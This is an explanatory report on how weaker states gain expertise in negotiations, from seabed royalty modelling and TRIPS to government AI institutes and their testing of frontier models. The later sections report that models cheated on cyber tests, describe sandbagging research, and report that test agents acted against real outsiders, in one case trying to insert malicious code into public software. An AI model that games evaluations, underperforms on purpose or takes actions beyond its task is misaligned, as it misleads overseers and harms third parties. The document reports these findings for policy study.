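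Σ (Rₜ − Cₜ − Pₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ = 0,

where R is income in year t, C is the miner's costs and P is what it pays the Authority. Delegates could try any set of payments and see what happened to r.

India's fee was a bad idea even for India. Suppose a company needs a return of 15 percent a year and pays $60 million five years before production starts. By the time production starts, the fee has cost it 60 × 1.15⁵, or about $121 million, which is equivalent to paying $18.7 million in each of the next 25 years. If the Authority discounts future payments at 5 percent a year, it would accept as little as $5.4 million a year instead of the fee. Any yearly payment between those two figures leaves both sides better off, although the Authority takes on more risk because it receives nothing if a mine fails.

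According to Fisher and Ury, the Indian delegate reconsidered when he saw that the fee would make mining almost impossible. The American government, the richest at the conference, had also been deferring to industry, and most of its information had come from mining companies. This became clear only when the outside model indicated that a mine could afford some initial fee.

Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, argued that models can help in this way when they appear independent and credible. Negotiators can use them to find gains for both sides, and to change position without seeming to give in to an opponent. The MIT project's independence was open to question, because the American government paid for it through its ocean agency and the State Department's Law of the Sea Office. Lance Antrim, who co-authored the 1978 model, later analysed a Norwegian proposal on payments with Sebenius,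 who served on the American delegation.

Poorer states had some reasons to trust the model anyway. The team had published its assumptions, and Quaker and Methodist groups that followed the talks arranged informal sessions where delegates could question the MIT researchers. The results were also awkward for Washington, which probably helped. *Negotiation as Discovery and Design* (Samarasan, 1990) lists three conditions for using a model in a dispute: all parties accept it, understand it at some level and feel that the process belongs to them. The seabed delegates came closer to meeting the first two than the third, since MIT had built the model without them. *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) recommends that negotiators build simple models together, partly because doing so exposes unrealistic assumptions that each side has kept to itself.

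The final terms moved most of the payments to the years when a mine would be earning money. Under the 1982 convention, a company would pay $1 million a year before production. Once production began, it could pay 5 percent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 percent after that. Or it could pay 2 to 4 percent plus a share of its mining profits that would rise from 35 to 70 percent as the mine recovered its costs and became more profitable. Such a scheme would have been hard to negotiate without a way to compare its effects with those of a flat fee.

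These terms never took effect. The Reagan administration reopened the American position in 1981 and voted against the convention the next year. Its ambassador, James Malone, said the mining provisions would deter development, and Koh, by then president of the conference, said he was "slightly incredulous", as Multinational Monitor (1982) reported. The administration objected mainly to matters the model did not cover, such as the compulsory sale of mining technology and how the Authority would make decisions. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash, and he later analysed both the agreement and its rejection in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984). In 1994 governments dropped the detailed payment terms to win over the industrial states, but the United States still did not join.

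Negotiation teachers often use this case, but it should be treated with caution. Nyhart built the model, Sebenius worked for one of the parties, and Fisher and Ury were Sebenius's colleagues at Harvard, so their accounts are not fully independent. Indian records would be better evidence of why India changed its position. The model was also less certain than it may have seemed to the negotiators. In 1980 the MIT team projected ten years of exploration before production, but by 1982 it expected 15, which would delay a mine's income and reduce its return.

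The same problem arose again when the Authority began to draft rules for actual mines. MIT (2022) modelled royalties for the Authority, assuming they would depend only on what happens at the collector, the machine that picks up the nodules. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) reported on a comparison of four models that differed over how quickly a mine would reach full production, what refining would cost and whether to count the manganese. These unknowns affected the result far more than fine adjustments to the royalty rate. A delegation with only one expert would do better to have that person question the models' inputs than argue over small changes in the rate.

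Some states now get expertise from seabed miners. Gerard Barron, who runs The Metals Company, joined one round of talks at the Authority as a representative of Nauru, according to Climate Home News' *Mining industry representatives join government delegations at UN talks*. Nauru, a Pacific island, sponsors one of his company's licences. Japan brought seven people from each of its two state-backed seabed mining bodies. Japan's ministries and universities can check what such advisers tell it, but Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would find it hard to tell its own interest in mining from the company's.

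### The lawyers of the small islands

Small island states found advisers with fewer conflicts of interest for the climate negotiations. In 1990 they formed the Alliance of Small Island States, which now has 39 members. Lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD), then a new organisation in London, worked for the alliance from early on. They drafted proposals, explained other countries' texts and sat in meetings as members of island delegations. Philanthropic foundations and sympathetic governments paid for much of the work.

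In September 1994 the alliance submitted the first draft of a climate protocol, which would have required industrial countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005. The draft gave the islands a place in every later discussion of targets, but they did not get the target they proposed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set cuts averaging about 5 percent, to be achieved between 2008 and 2012, and the United States never ratified it.

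The islands had more success with the temperature limit. Governments had settled on 2°C of warming as the threshold for danger, but from about 2008 the alliance campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C. Climate Analytics, a research institute in Berlin, supplied many of the calculations and made scientists available to the delegations. The islands also obtained a formal review of the 2°C goal, in which government delegates questioned climate scientists between 2013 and 2015. Its report concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit. Later in 2015, the Paris Agreement committed its parties to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

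That sequence seems to show that knowledge gave the islands influence, since they gained no economic or military power in those years. But the concession also required little of large emitters, because each government sets its own emissions target under the agreement. The larger states conceded less when large sums were at stake. The United States insisted that the accompanying decision rule out the article on loss and damage as a basis for liability or compensation.

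Borrowed advisers also have their own goals. The arrangement between FIELD's lawyers and the islands worked because both wanted strong climate rules. The lawyers might have helped less enthusiastically if an island government had wanted to trade a weaker target for more aid. They could also leave when their grants ended, taking with them their knowledge of why clauses were worded as they were.

### Who wrote the rules on patents

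Developing countries had no comparable help in negotiating the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. TRIPS requires members to grant patents for at least 20 years in nearly all fields of technology, including medicines. About 50 countries had granted no patents on medicines when the talks began in 1986.

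Peter Drahos, an Australian scholar of intellectual property, and the sociologist John Braithwaite interviewed many of the participants. Their book *Information Feudalism* (2002) describes how the chief executives of Pfizer and IBM helped set up a committee of about a dozen American companies, including DuPont, in 1986. The committee's staff persuaded business federations in Europe and Japan to support a common position, and in 1988 the three groups published a detailed proposal for the standards an agreement should contain. Much of the proposal resembles the final treaty. Drahos and Braithwaite think fewer than 50 people were mainly responsible for the outcome.

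The negotiations moved outwards through what Drahos calls circles of consensus. American and European officials agreed on a point first, then brought in Japan and Canada, then a larger group of friendly states. By the time most developing countries saw a text, the countries that drafted it had already made the compromises that mattered to them. Many of those developing countries had only a few diplomats in Geneva, who covered every subject in the trade round and knew little patent law.

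Drahos sets three conditions for fair bargaining: all the relevant interests have representatives, everyone has full information about the likely consequences, and nobody coerces anybody else. He thinks the TRIPS talks met none of them. As for information, delegates had nothing as widely used as the MIT model to estimate the agreement's effects before they signed. The World Bank later estimated, in 2001, that applying the agreement in full would bring the United States about $19 billion a year in extra net income from patents.

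Better information might not have changed the outcome for poorer countries in the negotiations over TRIPS, the trade agreement on intellectual property. India had trained patent lawyers, a large generic drug industry and a patent law designed to keep medicines cheap. In 1989 it submitted a detailed paper against the American approach. It understood what was at stake and still accepted the agreement. The United States had threatened trade sanctions against countries with weak patent laws, and in 1988 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on some Brazilian goods over drug patents. Rich countries were also offering better access to their markets for textiles and farm products, which many poorer governments valued more.

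Developing countries did better in 2001, when African governments led a campaign for a declaration on patents and public health. By then they had help from health charities, academic lawyers and the Quaker office in Geneva, and newspapers were reporting on the price of AIDS drugs in Africa. The declaration confirmed that governments may license others to make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. Advisers showed the African delegates which ambiguities in TRIPS they could use, but public anger made it politically difficult for Washington to refuse.

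### A law office that poor countries share

The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) in Geneva, which opened in 2001, is the best example of many governments pooling expertise. Roughly 50 governments belong to it. About a dozen are rich countries that finance it without using its lawyers, and the rest are developing countries. The least developed countries in the WTO can use the centre without joining. Governments entitled to legal opinions get them free, and those that want help in disputes pay rates that depend on their country's income and share of trade.

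ACWL (2026) reports that it gave 201 legal opinions in 2025, at the request of 36 countries, and has given more than 4,140 since it began. It has helped in 74 disputes, about a fifth of all those brought at the WTO in that time. Seventy government lawyers from 37 countries have also worked temporarily in the centre's office. When they go home, their governments have someone who can tell whether a legal claim is plausible.

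The least developed countries are the least consistent users of the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), which reports that thirteen of them sought its advice in 2024 and only eight in 2025. A ministry has to notice a legal problem before it can ask for advice about it, so governments need some expertise of their own to use even free advice.

The centre can help states win cases against large opponents. It helped Peru challenge a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. Peru won in 2002, and the European Union changed the rule the following year. But legal knowledge helps less when the losing side can ignore the result. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) notes that the WTO's Appellate Body still cannot hear appeals because members have not agreed on new judges. A government that loses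 can therefore block the ruling by appealing.

### What works for small delegations

The political scientist Diana Panke has done the most systematic research on small states in negotiations, mainly in the European Union and the UN General Assembly. She combined interviews and surveys of diplomats with statistics on how actively their countries took part. Small states were often silent because their ministries had no position or sent instructions too late. Some were much more active than others of a similar size, which suggests that organisation matters as well as population.

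The more active states focused on a few subjects and left the others. They also asked chairs, secretariats and campaign groups for information, and worked through regional coalitions that divided up the reading. Panke found that persuasion suits small states better than bargaining, since they have little to offer or withhold. But a technical argument persuades only if someone can defend it under questioning. Her measures capture activity better than success, because a delegation may speak often without changing anything and diplomats do not always judge their own influence accurately.

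Emily Jones, Carolyn Deere Birkbeck and Ngaire Woods studied trade negotiators from small states in *Manoeuvring at the Margins* (2010). Many of the obstacles that negotiators described were at home, including rapid staff turnover and little contact with the businesses that a deal would affect. Governments can fix these problems without becoming larger.

Each strategy has a drawback. A coalition must agree on a position that all its members can accept, which may leave out what one of them needs most. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg has argued that chairing gives a diplomat from a small country control of the agenda and confidential knowledge of what each side would accept. But a chair who openly favours his own government soon loses both. Koh was effective on seabed payments partly because Singapore had no mining company to protect.

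### Was power the real limit?

A sceptic could say that weak states lose because they lack power, and that better advice would not change the result. TRIPS supports this view, and so does a dispute over online gambling that Antigua and Barbuda won against the United States. The United States kept its restrictions even after the WTO authorised Antigua to retaliate by suspending intellectual property obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had good lawyers and a favourable ruling, but its economy was too small for retaliation to force the United States to comply.

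The objection explains less well why India changed its mind about the seabed fee, since nobody forced it to. India could not see without a calculation that its proposal would have reduced the money available to developing countries. William Habeeb's *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988) distinguishes a country's overall strength from its power on a particular issue, which depends on its alternatives and on how much it cares about the issue. With better knowledge, a government can learn that it has more or less power on an issue than it thought. China and India discovered in the ozone talks that they had more.

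A weak state gains most from expertise when the stronger side wants an agreement and would accept any of several versions. When the stronger side would rather walk away, as the Reagan administration did in 1982, or can punish a refusal, as it could in the TRIPS talks, expertise mainly helps the weaker state limit its losses, perhaps by obtaining a longer transition period or an exception it can use later.

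### States without an AI institute

Most governments would enter a negotiation over advanced AI in the weaker position. Nine countries and the European Union founded the international network of AI institutes in November 2024, and China and India set up their own bodies in early 2025. If the EU's AI Office counts for all 27 member states, that left 156 of the UN's 193 members without an institute. Even if ten more countries have opened one since, about three quarters still have none.

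States with few experts can get general advice on AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve as individuals and summarise research for all governments. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also summarises research, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. Delegations can learn from both what researchers know about a kind of risk, but neither is designed to give one government confidential advice overnight on whether a newly proposed clause would work.

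Training is easier to find than advice on a particular text. Singapore and Rwanda produced an *AI Playbook for Small States* in 2024 through a UN forum of more than 100 small countries, and China, the UN and several companies run courses for officials. Much of this help concerns how to use AI in public services. Many poorer governments want this because they treat AI governance as part of a larger effort to use AI for development, according to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). But such help does little to prepare an official to question a company's safety test.

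Kerry and colleagues also argue that many overlapping forums suit AI better than one central body, because they can adapt faster and no single failure stops the work. But many forums are harder for small states to cover. A ministry with two people who understand AI cannot send them to the UN, the standards bodies and a summit in the same month, and Panke's research suggests it will say nothing in most of them. Trade ministries with so few experts can call the lawyers in Geneva, but governments have not set up a comparable office for AI, with engineers on call who work only for the countries that ask for help.

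## What can government AI institutes do today?

A few governments now employ people who can test a frontier model themselves. Most of these people work in AI institutes, which are government or government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI. Britain set up one of the first in November 2023, and its institute publishes far more tests than most of the others. The others range from a regulator with legal powers over companies to loose networks of universities and agencies.

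### What each institute has to work with

In the table, years in brackets show the date of a figure, and some of these bodies have probably grown since. A dash means the information is not readily available to the public.

| Institute | Staff | Budget | Legal power over companies | Access to unreleased models | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year (2025) | None | Voluntary agreements | Many, including tests of unreleased American models |
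| US: CAISSI | – | $10 million (2024) | None | Voluntary agreements | Recently, mainly Chinese models |
| EU: AI Office | Over 125, many of them not technical (2025) | – | Can demand information, test models and seek fines | Can demand access to models on the EU market | Joint tests |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | About 30 (2025) | – | None | – | Testing guides, joint tests |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | – | S$50 million founding grant (2022) | None | – | Joint tests, which it has helped to lead |
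| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | About 30 planned (2025) | – | None, but a ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | – | Joint tests |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | – | C$50 million over five years | None | – | Joint tests |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Draws on universities | – | None | – | – |
| France: INESIA | Draws on existing agencies | No separate budget announced | None | – | Joint tests |
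| Australia: AI Safety Institute | – | A$29.9 million to set it up | None | – | – |
| China: CnAISDA | Draws on member institutions | – | None | – | None itself, but its members publish tests |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use those powers well, the office needs staff who know what to ask for. In 2025 the Commission offered outside contractors about €9 million to help it assess dangerous capabilities, so its staff must also be able to judge a contractor's work.

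Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise, but no law obliges companies to give it their models. It has working arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, but a company can withdraw that access.

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its current name appears in the title of NIST's official description of its work, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the centre tests a new kind of system. *What AI’s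 rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to improve the technology's image.

CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the US government's unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of "adversaries". NIST gives it a diplomatic task too: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign delegation can still learn from CAISI's results, but the centre represents the American side.

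Several other institutes mainly coordinate people who already work elsewhere. France's brings together the national cybersecurity agency and public research laboratories without being a separate legal body. India's works through universities, and Canada's funds research at other organisations. These arrangements are cheap and can produce good research, but they are less suited to testing a new model in the few days before its release, because that requires people who can drop other work.

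### From access to a published result

To test a model, an institute needs an agreement with the developer unless the model's parameters are public. The developer usually lets testers send requests to the model on the company's servers, and may also switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Testers then learn what the model can do, but they would need to test it with the safeguards on to see how easily a member of the public could get it to help with such requests.

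Next, the institute chooses a danger to investigate and designs tasks that represent it. For cyberattacks, the simplest tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the UK institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them, the institute reported.

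Puzzle results are weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a range, the model has to find its own way from one machine to the next and recover from its mistakes. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and rarely included the monitoring that real defenders use.

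The testers then give the model tools, instructions and a set amount of computing power. They have to be generous with these if they want to know what a determined attacker could achieve. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable models appeared, and even how fast the most advanced ones seemed to be improving. Two honest institutes could therefore report different abilities for the same model because one let it work longer.

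The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average has a 54 percent chance of failing 12 times in a row. But an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once.

Afterwards, staff read the records of what the model did, because its score can overstate or understate its abilities. The model may have cheated, for example by finding the answer through a flaw in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Models may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute studied this with a game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team, using ten detection methods, could not reliably identify them.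 Further training was the best way to bring out the hidden abilities, but an institute can do that only if the developer allows it or has published the model's parameters.

Finally, the institute tells the developer and its own government what it found, and decides how much to publish. It may leave out details that would help an attacker, so foreign governments may have to ask for the rest.

The UK institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, a program that it wrote and made free to use in 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model works on them and which tools it gets, and a "scorer" that checks whether the model succeeded. Inspect sends the tasks to the chosen model and records each step. Other users include METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models. The American centre has adapted one test to run on Inspect. It measures whether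 attackers can hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

The UK institute has also published dozens of ready-made tests and tools for reading the records. A ministry with two engineers could use these to repeat some published tests on models it can buy or download, but the software would not give them access to unreleased models. Public tests also become less informative over time, because developers may train new models on text that contains the questions and answers.

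### A break-in at a simulated company

The UK institute (AISI) recently tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. According to the accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test aimed to find out whether a model could discover and use a route into a network where the designers had not planted one. The institute's earlier test networks had contained deliberate weaknesses.

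The imaginary company did sensitive commercial research. Its network had separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own Windows accounts and administrators. It also had encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that protected individual machines, and a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

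Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to obtain a scrambled copy of the password of the research section's chief administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The institute told the model this goal but gave it no further help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
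|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known attacks, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

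At the median costs, all 23 successful runs would have used roughly $7,000 of computing, which almost any government could afford. The network was the expensive part, since the institute and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing it. A smaller country could probably run such a test if another government lent it the network, but would struggle to build one of its own.

The test was also quick. The institute examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November, and the public saw the institute's results two weeks later. The British government could therefore know something important about the model before most other governments.

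OpenAI had placed both Astra models in "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. One criterion for that category is that a model can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The institute's results support that rating, so Britain had its own evidence for a claim on which other governments had to rely on the company. Such a criterion could also help negotiators define which models an agreement covers, because a test for it already exists.

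The result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and that OpenAI released it with tighter ones. No security staff watched the network or responded, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. The institute had also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, is designed to stop intruders from stealing login secrets, which the models had to do.

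The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the company. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, which suggests that the mistake alone did not make the task easy. In the next version, the institute plans to test separately what models can do from outside the network and what they can do with a foothold inside it.

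Other limitations could have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and the institute did not measure how much they could help a human expert. It described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute has not yet tested other companies' models on this network, so the results cannot be used to rank OpenAI against its competitors.

### When testing goes wrong

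The models had no internet access in November partly because AI agents in an earlier test had acted against real people and organisations outside it. AISI reported that in July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. Agents acted against outsiders in ten of the 122 runs.

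The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into publicly available software.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the start of October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. It could then resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). One of the most experienced institutes in the world had lost control of a routine exercise, so a new institute would be wise to begin with less dangerous tests or to use another institute's secure systems.

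### Who takes these jobs

In 2025, the UK institute advertised packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year for technical staff. It reached those levels by adding a special allowance to the normal civil service salary, and for junior staff the allowance made up about half of the total. Leading AI companies in London often offered research engineers more than £200,000, before any shares. The EU's AI Office hires many technical specialists on contracts with basic pay starting at a little over €4,000 a month, although EU staff pay less tax than most people.

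The UK institute has still grown, from more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 to over 100 now, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It opened an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. Recruits get early access to powerful models, a lot of computing power and work that affects government decisions. Academic jobs rarely offer all three. Smaller institutes can offer less of this, so they would probably find it harder to make up for low pay.

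Governments can also use experts without hiring them. The UK institute has paid rewards for new tests, worked with security companies and helped raise £27 million for research on controlling advanced AI, which supported 60 projects in its first round. A 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States provided for staff exchanges between their institutes. Outside researchers can deepen an institute's knowledge, but a ministry still needs its own staff when it must have an answer overnight.

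Staff hired from AI companies know how developers build and test models, so they may notice when a company's account leaves something out. They may also share their former employer's assumptions or hope to work there again. The ozone treaty's technical panel had a similar problem with engineers recruited from industry and reduced it by mixing people whose employers had competing interests. An institute could similarly avoid putting a company's former staff in sole charge of testing that company's models.

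The institutes publish little about how many staff leave, so it is hard to tell whether they are keeping the people they train. Changes in leadership are easier to see. Adam Beaumont was the UK institute's director in December 2025, but by November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's leaders have the Prime Minister's attention, since he read parts of that letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

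### Trouble at the American centre

In 2026, the government removed the head of the American centre after four days in the job, and officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

Both events show that a government can have capable testers and still stop them from telling anyone what they found. Neither implies that the centre's tests were poor. Other countries are affected too, because most governments cannot test unreleased American models themselves. If the centre finds a danger and does not publish it, those governments have to rely on the company or hope that Britain has tested the same model.

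The centre still issues advice on methods under its new name. NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The UK institute did not measure uplift in its Zero Energy test. Such guidance helps other governments run better tests, but it does not include what Washington has learned about a particular model.

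Most of the centre's recent published evaluations have been of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Their developers have released the parameters, so other institutes can check the American results. The UK institute found that these two models performed about as well in cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

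This result gives third countries something to compare with Washington's claims about Chinese technology. It does not disprove Scott Bessent's remark that China was many years behind, because he was talking about chips. AISI cautioned that the result may not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

### China's network

China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, though foreign observers often describe it as China's counterpart to the AI institutes. The organisations include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. CnAISDA represents them abroad and brings Chinese experts together to advise on policy, but it does not test models itself.

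CnAISDA's members do the safety testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and manipulation of users. The Academy runs a series of safety tests for Chinese models. A foreign institute that wants to run a joint experiment would therefore have to work with one or more members, even if CnAISDA arranged the first meeting.

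Some members also have a stake in the results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, and people from Tsinghua founded Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2. Their engineers understand the models well but are less independent of the developers than government testers in London or Washington. A foreign government would want to see their methods and test records, just as it would if an American company had tested its own model.

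### Can two institutes get the same answer?

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not a founder. By February 2026 the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes what members had mostly been doing, which was learning to measure models in the same way.

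In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, a small trial of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found that small differences in method, including how each institute had installed the model, could change the results. A delegation that compared two countries' scores without knowing this could have mistaken a difference in computer settings for a disagreement about risk.

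A second exercise tested how well two open models followed their safety rules in ten languages, including Japanese, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers, and speakers of the languages disagreed with it often enough that the institutes recommended human checks. Kenya had no large testing laboratory, but the exercise needed people who could judge answers in Kiswahili, much as the chemical weapons talks needed Finland's chemists.

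The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cyber tests. The organisers were more interested in methods than in scores, because agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots. An agent takes many steps, and a small difference early on, such as a tool that fails to load, can lead to a completely different sequence of actions. The institutes have to agree on the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power before they can compare results.

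Two institutes can also test a model together. The British and American institutes did this before the release of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. In July 2026 they jointly concluded that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Joint testing removes many differences in method, but both governments then make the same mistakes.

The institutes have no test as strict as the proficiency tests for laboratories that test for chemical weapons, where the graders know what each sample contains. Nobody knows the full abilities of a new frontier model, so two institutes that agree about it may both have missed something. The British sandbagging game shows one way to make findings checkable, because the team that trained the models knew which ones were deliberately underperforming. Institutes could exchange such models and compare how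 well each identifies the underperforming ones.

For now, the network relies on shared advice. It has published lists of practices its members agree on and questions they have not settled, and it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

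## Do governments depend on a few AI companies and on Washington?

Britain's AI Security Institute is among the best-equipped bodies of its kind, but in September 2026 it lost early access to some of the most capable American models. No law entitled it to test them. The companies had let it do so voluntarily, and the White House asked two of them to wait.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

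The arrangement still worked in June. Anthropic said that the British institute and the US government had both tested its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations that look for software weaknesses to fix.

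On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, again only for approved partners. Kelly (2026), citing a Financial Times article, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the British institute had not received the model before the launch, although similar American bodies had. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

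On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly covered the models released that week (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

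It is unclear when the White House first asked the companies to stop sharing models, and how firmly. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it "ordered" them to stop and that this led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. If so, the order came weeks before anyone reported it. Stan describes a request that Anthropic appeared to have complied with. A company can refuse a request, but neither company would say whether it had considered refusing.

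A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for making partners wait. Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before they received the models, and it expected to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since the government could use the time to repair them. It is a weaker reason for making British testers wait, because they usually work on the developer's servers and Britain has its own hospitals and power networks to protect. The second reason is a claim to priority, and it would apply to any ally and any model.

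Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately against the decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, restoring the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A month later the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which is better evidence that access had been restored. Britain doesn't seem to have softened its position in return. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

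Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between Politico's report and the reversal. They conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and that only legislation could give it a right to the models. The institute's staff, money and three years of experience gave it no right to Mythos 5.1. Its skill may have helped it regain access, because Washington and the companies benefit from its tests, though the press reports mention only the minister's lobbying. A country with neither a strong institute nor a close alliance with Washington would have less to bargain with.

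The interruption did limited damage. Once a model was on sale, the institute could pay to use it like any other customer, so it lost early access to those models and the chance to test them with their safeguards switched off. It could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale to the public.

### Washington's other controls

The administration had begun to control access to new models on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. Under the scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to help decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and the two choose together which "trusted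 partners" will receive it early. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

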